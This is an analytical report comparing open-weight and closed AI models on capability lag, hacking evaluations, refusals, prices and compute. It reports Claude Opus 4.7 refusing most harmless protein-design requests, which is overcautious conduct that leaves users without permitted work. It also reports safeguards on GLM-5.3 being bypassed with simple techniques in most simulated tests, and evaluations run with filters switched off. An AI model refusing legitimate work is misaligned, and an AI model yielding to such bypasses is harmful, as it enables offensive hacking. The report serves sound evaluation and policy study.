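The two governments' separate tests agree closely on narrow skills. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. It had GLM-5.2 write exploits for 41 flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser, and scored each exploit by how far it got. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points, GPT-5.5 earned 40.7%, and Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview earned 57.2%. Each score has a standard error of about one point, so the gaps are much too large to be due to chance.

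Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came out in July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does not give its lag behind the frontier in months. The paper's overall estimate of Kimi K3's ability has a wide margin of error because it rests on the browser exploits alone. Kimi K3 scored 32% on those, ahead of GLM-5.2. But it never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, the most serious result, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models did so six or seven times.

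These results show that both scores and lags can understate the practical gap between models. A security tester who needs a working exploit cannot use one that is two-thirds finished, so a model that scores 32% is further behind the best models in practice than it appears from the scores.

By autumn the best open-weight model for hacking was GLM-5.3. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimated that it was six to seven months behind the best closed models. He used a hacking-only version of Epoch AI's index, which Epoch AI originally built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can construct exploits. Lyptus Research estimated a gap of 5.7 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete.

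The difference between AISI's July estimate of four to seven months and Epoch AI's October estimate of six to seven is more likely due to Mythos Preview than to the gap growing again. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and Epoch AI placed it about seven months ahead of the existing trend. AISI had warned that its July result didn't show whether open-weight models would match that jump. Open-weight models seem to have come close within about six months. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compare GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview in its ability to build complete exploits on its own. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had argued for restricting such models, but Epoch AI's dates fit their account.

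### Unreleased models, fallbacks and trends

The measured gap depends on whether the frontier includes models that most people can't use. Only selected partners could use Mythos Preview, so for everyone else the relevant comparison with GLM-5.2 in July was GPT-5.5. Comparing against GPT-5.5 instead of Mythos Preview cuts the gap on browser exploits from 36 points to 19. Epoch AI notes that leading companies don't always release their best models, so its four-month estimate may understate how far ahead those companies are. Practitioners gain nothing from models they can't use, but a study of what the largest companies can build should include them.

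Safeguards create a similar problem. When CAISI and AISI tested the abilities of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, they switched off the US models' external filters. The results therefore show what the US models can do without those filters, which is more than most customers will get from them on hacking tasks.

Commercial indices usually test what customers get. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index scores Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as deployed systems with fallbacks. On September 1, the best open-weight model was two points behind Fable 5 on that index. When Artificial Analysis first tested Fable 5 in June, about 8% of tasks went to a fallback. If the share was still similar and the fallback got more than a quarter of those tasks right, counting those tasks as failures would lower Fable 5's score by more than two points and put it behind the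 open-weight model. The open-weight model could therefore perform better than Fable 5 for an API customer with no fallback.

A score that includes fallbacks is too high for one purpose, but it may also understate the underlying model's capability, because Fable 5 might have done better than its fallback on the blocked tasks.

Researchers also disagree about whether the gap is shrinking. AISI's figures show it shrinking, at least for hacking. Epoch AI's general estimate rose from three months to four. The comparison of 17 benchmarks shows the gap growing since January 2025 on both public and private tests. Part of the disagreement comes from that starting date, because DeepSeek-R1 came out that month and was unusually close to the frontier. Almost any trend that begins there will show open-weight models falling behind. The lag also varies widely between releases. On Raschka's index, the lag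 on release day was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon Ergo. With that much variation, a couple of new models can make a trend appear to start or end.

Estimates of how far Kimi K3 lags behind the frontier also vary widely. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi put the gap at no less than four months and most likely six, which is twice Raschka's figure. thezvi also expected the model to do worse in practice than on benchmarks.

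### What a few months are worth

One way to make a lag in months more useful to someone choosing a model is to translate it into the length of task that a model can handle. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours.

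Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and estimated that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind. Closed models' time horizons doubled every 5.5 months, so a lag of *L* months means the frontier model can handle tasks 2<sup>*L*/5.5</sup> times as long. The table applies this formula to several of the lags above.

| Lag | Ratio of task lengths | Follower's time horizon if the frontier model's is 12 hours |
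|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 | 8.2 hours |
| 4.4 months (Mozilla) | 1.7 | 6.9 hours |
| 6 months | 2.1 | 5.6 hours |
| 8 months | 2.7 | 4.4 hours |

A four-month lag therefore means being able to hand over a little less than a day of work instead of a day and a half. Mozilla, which favors open models, concludes that either kind of model can do tasks of under eight hours and that neither can do tasks of more than twelve. Those cutoffs are too sharp, because a model fails half the time at its time horizon and its success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. Models released since February also handle longer tasks. But Mozilla is right that the importance of the gap depends on the length of the task. Someone who gives a model ten-minute jobs and checks each result will hardly notice a four-month gap, but someone who leaves it to work overnight will notice it often.

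Scores on CAISI's scale convert more directly into success rates. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, each with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 28 points. A difference of 460 points multiplies the odds of success by about 14. The last column below uses the break-even formula, 1 − *b*/*a*, for a customer with no fallback.

| DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate | GPT-5.5's predicted success rate | Share GPT-5.5 could refuse before losing its lead |
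|---|---|---|
| 90% (easy tasks) | 99% | 9% |
| 50% | 93% | 46% |
| 10% (hard tasks) | 61% | 84% |

The difficulty of the tasks determines how often a frontier model with a given lead can refuse requests and still do better than an open-weight model. A refusal rate of one in ten is enough to make the open-weight model the better choice on tasks it usually gets right, but on tasks it usually gets wrong, the frontier model could refuse most requests and still complete more of them.

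CAISI's scores show that GPT-5.5's advantage varies by subject, but these figures are based on the assumption that it is equally large in all of them. GPT-5.5 could refuse 44% of tasks on PortBench before its score fell to DeepSeek V4's. The limit is 6% on GPQA and zero on one of the mathematics competitions, where both models scored 96%.

Outside science and programming, the evidence is thinner. Mozilla reports that Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work such as writing reports and analyses. If those points work like chess ratings, graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. The gap was much larger on finding several pieces of information in a very long document, where Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41%. On website design, Kimi K3 was ahead of every closed model when it came out. Most of these figures come from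 the companies that sell the models, so the exact numbers deserve less trust than CAISI's.

Developers don't seem to regard inadequate performance as the main obstacle to using open models. In a survey of about 1,400 developers that Mozilla helped run, 17% named it as a challenge, fewer than named computing costs (27%), security or compliance (26%) or maintenance (24%).

### Prices

Open-weight models are usually cheaper, but list prices are a poor guide to how much cheaper. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model of similar ability. Per million tokens, DeepSeek charged $1.74 for new input and $3.48 for output, while OpenAI charged $0.75 and $4.50. On tasks that both models solved, DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's. The cost of a task also depends on how many input and output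 tokens each model uses.

Cost per task is therefore more useful. The first two rows of the table are AISI's figures for hacking tasks that both models solved every time, so they are also costs per success. The last two rows, which Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in July, are average costs per task on its Intelligence Index, whether or not the model succeeded.

| Closed model | Open-weight model | Closed model's cost as a multiple |
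|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $0.28 | 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.8: $1.80 | Kimi K3: $0.94 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol: $1.04 | Kimi K3: $0.94 | 1.1 |

The savings range from enormous to trivial. Thezvi points out that Kimi K3 saves little compared with GPT-5.6 Sol partly because its developer runs benchmarks at maximum effort, where K3 typically uses many more tokens than Sol does on similar tests. The newest open-weight models are also larger and more expensive than their predecessors.

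These prices change quickly. On August 16, according to Mozilla, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6. Even if its whole cost per hacking task had risen by the larger factor, it would be $1.29, about a tenth of what Opus 4.5 cost. AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models on other companies' servers, so it may have paid different amounts. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines also has to pay for hardware and maintenance staff.

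The open-weight model is often the better buy for tasks that both models can do, regardless of what the frontier model refuses. The frontier model is worth its higher price for tasks that the open-weight model fails.

### Open-weight models are not a stand-in for lightly aligned ones

Nearly all of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, and CAISI's trend lines compare Chinese models with American ones. Neither compares lightly aligned models with heavily aligned ones.

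Some closed models refuse very little. In Weidener and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 refused most harmless protein-design requests, while Gemini 3.1 Pro refused very few. Gemini scores 156.6 on Epoch AI's index and Opus scores 156.2, a difference well within the margin of error, and Google released its model two months earlier. In April 2026, a protein designer frustrated by refusals could have switched to Gemini without falling behind in general ability, although the index doesn't measure protein design specifically.

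Some open-weight models are relatively strict. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused more dangerous biology questions than any other open-weight model that Marshall and colleagues tested, and it scores only 140.8. OpenAI released it in the same week as GPT-5, which scores 150.0. The nine-point gap reflects OpenAI's decision to publish the weights of a smaller model and sell access to a better one, not a difference in the developer's skill or access to chips. Open and closed models also differ in the computing power used to train them.

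The two comparisons come closest to matching in offensive security. GLM-5.3 is the best open-weight model in that field, and Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. None of those techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. A frontier model six months ahead may refuse nearly everything a penetration tester without verified access asks for, leaving them with only the older capabilities of the open-weight model. A tester with verified access gets the full six-month advantage.

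## Who has the compute

The amount of compute a company owns, the amount it uses, and the amount it uses to train new models can be very different, though discussions of AI compute often conflate them. OpenAI owns very little of its hardware but probably used more compute than any other developer in 2025. Google probably owns more AI compute than any other company, but its AI lab gets only about half of it.

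### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate covers chips made by Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, but misses some owners. It converts chips to H100-equivalents (H100e) using their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so it ignores differences in memory and in the connections between chips.

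The 71% figure mostly covers companies that rent chips to other firms, supply their own AI labs, and run products such as systems that choose which ads people see. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not rank these uses by size because the companies disclose too little. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. In 2025, Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google.

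Companies that own compute still have some power over the AI developers that rent it. In its October 2026 prospectus for a planned stock market listing, Anthropic warned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). All three compete with Anthropic, but they have also invested in it and buy its models, so they would lose money if they denied it the chips it needs.

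### How much the leading developers use

The table shows estimates of the compute that five US developers rented or used for all their AI work. The 2025 figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and most of the 2024 figures come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is the AI lab of the rocket company SpaceX.

| Developer | End of 2024 (million H100e) | End of 2025 (million H100e) | 90% range for 2025 | Growth in 2025 |
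|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 4.5× |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 3.8× |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 5.7× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 4.0× |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 3.0× |

The order at the top is uncertain, since DeepMind could easily have had more compute than OpenAI. Epoch AI is almost certain that Anthropic had much less than OpenAI, although the estimated ranges for the two companies overlap.

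### From electricity and money to chips

Developers rarely publish how many chips they use, so Epoch AI works backwards from other numbers. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The conversion is

compute = power × (H100e per chip) / (power per chip).

An H100, with its share of the surrounding computer equipment, draws about 1,450 watts. A newer Nvidia GB200 draws about 2,090 watts and does the work of 2.53 H100s. A megawatt therefore supports about 690 H100 equivalents (H100e) if the chips are H100s, or 1,210 if they are GB200s. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's purchases each year resembled Nvidia's overall sales, which works out to roughly 890 H100e per megawatt and 1.74 million in total.

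The biggest doubt is what the 1.9 gigawatts include. If they cover cooling and other building systems as well as computers, the total falls to just over a million. Epoch AI gives that reading a 10% chance, partly because OpenAI's spending supports the higher figure. The spending method divides money by rental prices:

compute = annual spending rate / (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours).

OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which implies about 1.64 million H100e. The two methods' estimates differ more for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives about 0.51 million H100e and the other gives 0.38 million.

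The 2025 figure for Anthropic is less certain because it depends on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of power capacity, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in making its rival look small. But spending suggests an even bigger gap. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion, 42% as much as OpenAI, while according to the memo it had about three quarters of OpenAI's power capacity. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less per chip. One Amazon campus in Indiana alone held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips for Anthropic, equivalent to 470,000 H100s, so a total above one million is plausible.

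For Google and Meta, Epoch AI starts with the chips the parent company owns. Google had about 5 million H100e, of which perhaps 69% were running. Epoch AI multiplies that running capacity by DeepMind's estimated share of 46% to get 1.58 million H100e. Google has said that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business, but DeepMind's share of each half is largely guesswork, and its overall share could be from a third to two thirds. Meta's figure depends on a similar guess about how many of its chips are used to recommend posts and advertisements.

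SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because SpaceX has published chip counts for its Colossus data centers in Memphis. Even so, its median is 635,000 in the documentation and 615,000 in the launch announcement.

### Their share of the world's compute

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, but some were not yet installed. About 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

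Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concluded that the five labs probably used less than half of the total. The later medians are consistent with this, at 38% of 16 million. Dividing them by 12 million instead, to allow for a longer delay, gives 51%, but that overstates the share because Google and Meta would also have had fewer chips running. Adjusting for this with Epoch AI's ranges lowers the share to roughly 47%.

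So a few frontier labs did not hold most of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably went to recommendation systems, smaller developers, and models for images, biology and robotics. But a rival developer can't train on chips that are running another company's recommendation system, so the amount of compute any single rival had matters more for competition than the labs' share of the total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) describes these five as the developers with the most compute, which would put every other developer below SpaceXAI's 0.6 million. Epoch AI knows little about the internal labs at Microsoft and Amazon, though, so one of those could be an exception.

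The five labs' share of all chips sold to date rose from around 22% in 2024 to 31% a year later. The 2024 figure is based on the labs' medians for that year, which add up to about 1.5 million H100e, and on the tripling of the world's stock in 2025.

You gives an illustration of how far this could go. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple what they use every year, while the world total triples. After *t* years their share is

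20% × (4/3)<sup>*t*</sup>,

which doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the supply of chips.

Data from late 2026 suggest that the leading AI companies' share of computing power is still rising. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, while its *Leading AI companies* puts the growth in compute spending at about fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Spending is an imperfect measure of computing power, because some of the extra money has gone on higher prices.

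### Serving customers, experiments and final training runs

A lab uses only part of its compute to make better models. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about equally between serving its roughly one billion users and research and development (R&D), which left about 900,000 H100e for R&D at the end of the year. In 2024, a larger share went to R&D.

Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments, such as trying out new training methods or mixtures of data, and to other research. The rest went to final training runs, the long calculations that produce the weights of released models. Epoch AI saw the same pattern at other labs. If it also held in 2025, final runs took less than a quarter of OpenAI's total compute.

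The largest training run Meta disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s. Meta's AI lab probably had the equivalent of 248,000 H100s at the end of 2024, so the run used 13% of that total. A lab's chip count therefore greatly overstates the compute used to train any one model, although the lab's experiments may also have improved that model.

Anthropic has spent more on compute for R&D than for serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 it spent $4.1 billion on compute for training and research and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with less than a third estimated to have gone to serving customers. The R&D share apparently did not fall as sales grew rapidly, though the two sources may define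 the categories differently.

If the shares of spending that OpenAI and Anthropic devoted to R&D in 2025 also applied to their chips at the end of that year, OpenAI had about 0.87 million H100e for R&D and Anthropic about 0.72 million. OpenAI's lead would then be about 20% in R&D compute, compared with 46% in total compute.

### New capacity in 2026

Anthropic's spending on compute rose from $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to nearly $10 billion in the third. In May it agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1, which holds about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. The Indiana campus grew by about 200,000 H100e in the first half of the year. Those two additions alone would take Anthropic to about 1.7 million H100e, roughly what OpenAI had six months earlier. OpenAI has also kept growing, and planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

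SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100 equivalents by the middle of the year but left only about 1.1 million for its own lab. It also agreed to rent another 110,000 chips to Google from October. SpaceX therefore became a supplier to two of its rivals, even though it had the least compute of the five developers. A lab's access to chips can change within months without anyone building a data center.

Short-term commitments supplied $5.0 billion of Anthropic's third-quarter compute, according to its updated prospectus (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The company says this compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

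Google's contract with SpaceX shows roughly how much more. It costs $920 million a month for probably about 280,000 H100e, or roughly $4.50 per H100e-hour. Three-year contracts in August 2025 cost around $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour. The two prices may not cover the same services, and market prices rose in between, but a buyer who needs chips quickly still pays a lot more. That probably hurts small developers most, since they can't sign contracts years ahead.

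The largest published figures are commitments to future spending. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion over about two decades, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. Spread evenly over 20 years, that would be $45 billion a year, not much above its spending rate in the third quarter. The payments probably won't be even, because its chip leases run for about five years and only some of the power contracts last 20 years.

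OpenAI has also increased its planned compute spending, from the figure of about $600 billion it gave investors in February to $856 billion in a July presentation, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* that the company leased the campus in August. Ten gigawatts is about five times the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

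Neither company could pay for this from its own profits. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 but had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes one of these arrangements. Lenders committed $34.5 billion to a separate company, which buys more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic. The lease payments repay the loans. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promises to cover most of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying.

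Most of the debt with that promise carries 5.75% interest. The rest of the debt carries 8.5%, partly because its lenders get repaid last. OpenAI's suppliers also invest in it. Nvidia and Amazon, which both provide it with compute, account for $80 billion of the $110 billion in new investment announced in OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). A newcomer without such backers would have to pay more for its chips and might not be able to borrow the money.

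### Chinese companies and export controls

Epoch AI has so far estimated compute by developer only for US companies, so it has no comparable figures for DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba or the French company Mistral. Its ownership data put all Chinese companies in one group, but the numbers above give a rough upper limit for that group.

If five US companies owned 71% of about 20 million H100e, everyone else owned about 5.8 million. Colossus accounted for about 0.55 million of that. The remaining 5.2 million or so belonged to CoreWeave and other cloud companies, governments, universities, and every company in China. China's AI companies together therefore owned less than the five US labs used, and probably less than Google alone owned.

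One reason is that US export controls restrict sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, so Nvidia and AMD designed weaker ones that complied with the rules at the time. Nvidia's H800 kept the H100's arithmetic speed but had slower connections between chips, a disadvantage when thousands of them train one model. The later H20 has only about 15% of the H100's peak speed, but its fast memory helps it serve users. Counting in H100e therefore overstates what an H800 can contribute to a large training run and understates how well an H20 can run a trained model for users.

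Chinese companies also buy Huawei's Ascend chips. The SAVeR² safety training of DeepSeek-R1 described earlier ran on 1,024 of them, so the chips can handle at least that kind of post-training.

The ownership figures miss some of the compute Chinese developers use. Epoch AI excludes smuggled chips and attributes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad to their foreign owners. Controls on chip sales therefore limit what Chinese companies can own more tightly than what they can use.

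Money also limits China's six leading AI firms, which earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Even without export controls, they could not pay for fleets of that size out of their AI revenue. Alibaba could draw on its other businesses, but a smaller start-up would need investors. These figures do not measure how much of the difference in capability comes from compute.

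### Universities and public programs

Universities fell behind well before the current round of building. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues reported that all-academic teams had become rarer in compute-intensive research, especially on large general-purpose models, and that academics were increasingly working with models companies had already trained. They worried that influential models would get less outside scrutiny, and recommended publicly funded computing infrastructure as one remedy.

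Most of the controlled alignment experiments described earlier used fine-tuned versions of open models from companies such as Alibaba and Meta. Tice and colleagues trained their models from scratch, but OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, running at peak speed, could have done the computing for one of them in 41 seconds. Only a frontier lab or an equally rich company could train matched versions of a frontier model from scratch, with and without safety training.

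## How far compute explains the gap

The companies with the most compute also build most of the best models. More chips may make models better, or a company with good researchers may build good models and spend the revenue on chips. Both probably happen, but it is harder to say how much of a frontier lab's lead would disappear if its rivals had the same hardware.

### How compute could produce a lead

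When developers train language models with more compute, the models predict text more accurately, and the improvement follows a regular curve called a scaling law. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a large study in which such trends held over a millionfold range. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this version:

*L* = 1070 *C*<sup>−0.155</sup> + 1.7.

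*C* is the training compute in FLOP. *L* is the loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability, on average, to the token that comes next. The 1.7 is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, because human text is never fully predictable.

The formula predicts a loss of 1.855 for a model trained with 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and 1.807 for one trained with 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, about eleven times as much. The typical probability of the correct token rises from 15.6% to 16.4%, and under the formula no amount of compute could raise it above 18.3%. The extra compute removes 31% of the loss that compute can remove, and removing half of it would take about 87 times the compute.

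These differences can matter a lot, even though they look tiny. For example, a model has to learn arithmetic to predict the few tokens in ordinary text that depend on it.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, adjusting for each model's developer and release period. Ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a model's score from 70% to 84%.

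A large fleet of chips also lets a lab run more experiments at a realistic scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) points out that some of the most valuable inventions look unimpressive in small tests. A lab that can only run small tests may discard them.

Better models bring in money for more chips. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its compute spending was set to double the next quarter. Compute is therefore partly a result of having good models, so a simple correlation between compute and model quality overstates how much compute improves models.

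### Training compute and scores of individual models

If training compute alone determined capability, the models trained with the most compute would score highest. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and its capability index. The figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Kimi K2.5's | Index score (uncertainty range) |
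|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.6 | 126.0 (121.5–134.0) |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 86 | 147.4 (144.4–154.3) |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 0.8 | 140.8 (135.3–148.0) |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 11 | 150.0 (146.4–157.6) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 0.7 | 146.5 (143.3–152.5) |
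| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1 | 148.2 (145.1–154.6) |

GPT-5 used 11 times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5 and scored less than two points higher. Grok 4 used 86 times as much as Kimi K2.5 and scored slightly lower than it. The uncertainty ranges of all three models overlap, so their true order could easily be different.

Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months after GPT-5 and almost seven after Grok 4, and training methods improved in the meantime. *Meek Models* assumes that better algorithms make a given amount of compute 2.8 times as effective each year. At that rate, Kimi K2.5's compute would have been about 1.6 times as effective as GPT-5's and 1.8 times as effective as Grok 4's. After this adjustment, GPT-5 still had about 7 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, and Grok 4 about 49 times as much, so general progress explains only a little of how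 Kimi K2.5 caught up.

If the speculative estimates are roughly right, these comparisons show that a follower can match a frontier model about half a year later with far less training compute. They don't show that OpenAI could have built GPT-5 in August 2025 with a tenth of the compute, or that Moonshot would gain nothing from ten times more. The figures also leave out the compute used for earlier experiments and for any model whose outputs Kimi K2.5 learned from. The companies align their models differently, so the scores can't show how much alignment raises or lowers performance.

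GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b, two OpenAI models from the same week, make a cleaner comparison. GPT-5 used about 13 times as much compute and scored nine points higher. If compute explained that whole difference, ten times the compute would add about eight points, which equals the average gap between the best open-weight and closed models in early 2026. One pair of models can't establish a rule, but it suggests that compute could plausibly account for a gap of that size.

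Compute explains much less of the progress over time. GPT-5 had only about three times GPT-4's training compute, but it scored 24 points higher. Better data and training methods must have contributed a great deal, especially the training in long reasoning that GPT-4 lacked. OpenAI probably needed a lot of compute for experiments to develop those methods, and the table doesn't include that compute.

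Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute, which seems to conflict with this. But they get that figure by breaking down the scores of the top models in their data. Those models' compute grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, so it was bound to account for most of the difference. Compute explained 32% of the differences in scores across all 809 models, and 45% among the major developers' models.

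They also found that efficiency varies widely within a single company. After adjusting for developer and release period, a model at the 90th percentile of the major developers' models used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th percentile. GPT-5's elevenfold compute advantage over Kimi K2.5 is small compared with that spread, so it is unsurprising that the two models scored about the same. Grok 4's 86-fold advantage is harder to explain unless xAI used its compute badly or the estimate is wrong.

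### Compute and rank among the frontier labs

Anthropic had about 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025, fewer than OpenAI or Google DeepMind, yet its Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's index in December 2026. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) fitted trend lines to Epoch AI's index and found that Anthropic's best models, even excluding the restricted Mythos Preview, had also improved faster than OpenAI's, gaining about 18 points a year compared with about 14.

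However, OpenAI probably had only about 20% more research compute than Anthropic, so Google is a better counterexample. DeepMind probably had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, but in May 2026 Epoch AI judged it behind both Anthropic and OpenAI at autonomous programming tasks.

Elon Musk's AI company gives mixed evidence. In November 2026, Musk said that the unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* in the International Business Times UK. He also predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months. The lag he described fits the compute explanation, since his company had about half of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025. But Grok 4 had shown a year earlier that a huge training run doesn't guarantee the best model.

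Compute seems to determine which companies can compete at the frontier more than which of them leads. A lab with 1.2 million H100 equivalents can beat one with 1.7 million if it has better data or makes better research decisions. But no company has yet held the lead for long with a tenth of its rivals' compute.

### How followers make up for a smaller fleet

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asks whether companies that spend so much less can use their compute efficiently enough to keep up. A method can narrow the gap only if it helps them more than it helps the leaders.

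Labs with less compute probably don't invent better algorithms faster than the leading labs do. DeepSeek has invented several, and a company short of chips has good reason to take risks on ideas that save compute. But the leading labs can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Ho estimates that junior researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Companies with a lot of compute also developed modern large language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

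Copying published or rumored methods takes less compute than developing them. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, perhaps a tenth of what o1 took, though the figure for o1 is a guess.

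Even a follower that learned every detail of a new model on its release day would need perhaps three months to train its own version, and the leader would keep improving during that time. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they can't be copying most of their methods. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their models.

Distillation favors followers more clearly, because only a weaker model has much to learn from a stronger one. DeepSeek fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time. R1 scored 71.5% on the GPQA science test, while the fine-tuned models scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters, 49.1% with 7 billion and 33.8% with 1.5 billion. Small models can therefore learn a lot from a larger one, but the smallest gain less of its ability.

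Ho estimates that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs by several times across a broad range of skills, and by much more for a narrow skill such as competition mathematics. But distilled models may be tuned to particular benchmarks and do worse elsewhere, followers still need large-scale reinforcement learning, and leaders can withhold their best models. Ho concludes that distillation narrows a tenfold gap but probably doesn't close it. He calls the evidence limited, but his estimate fits the table above, where Kimi K2.5 had about a seventh of GPT-5's compute after allowing for general progress.

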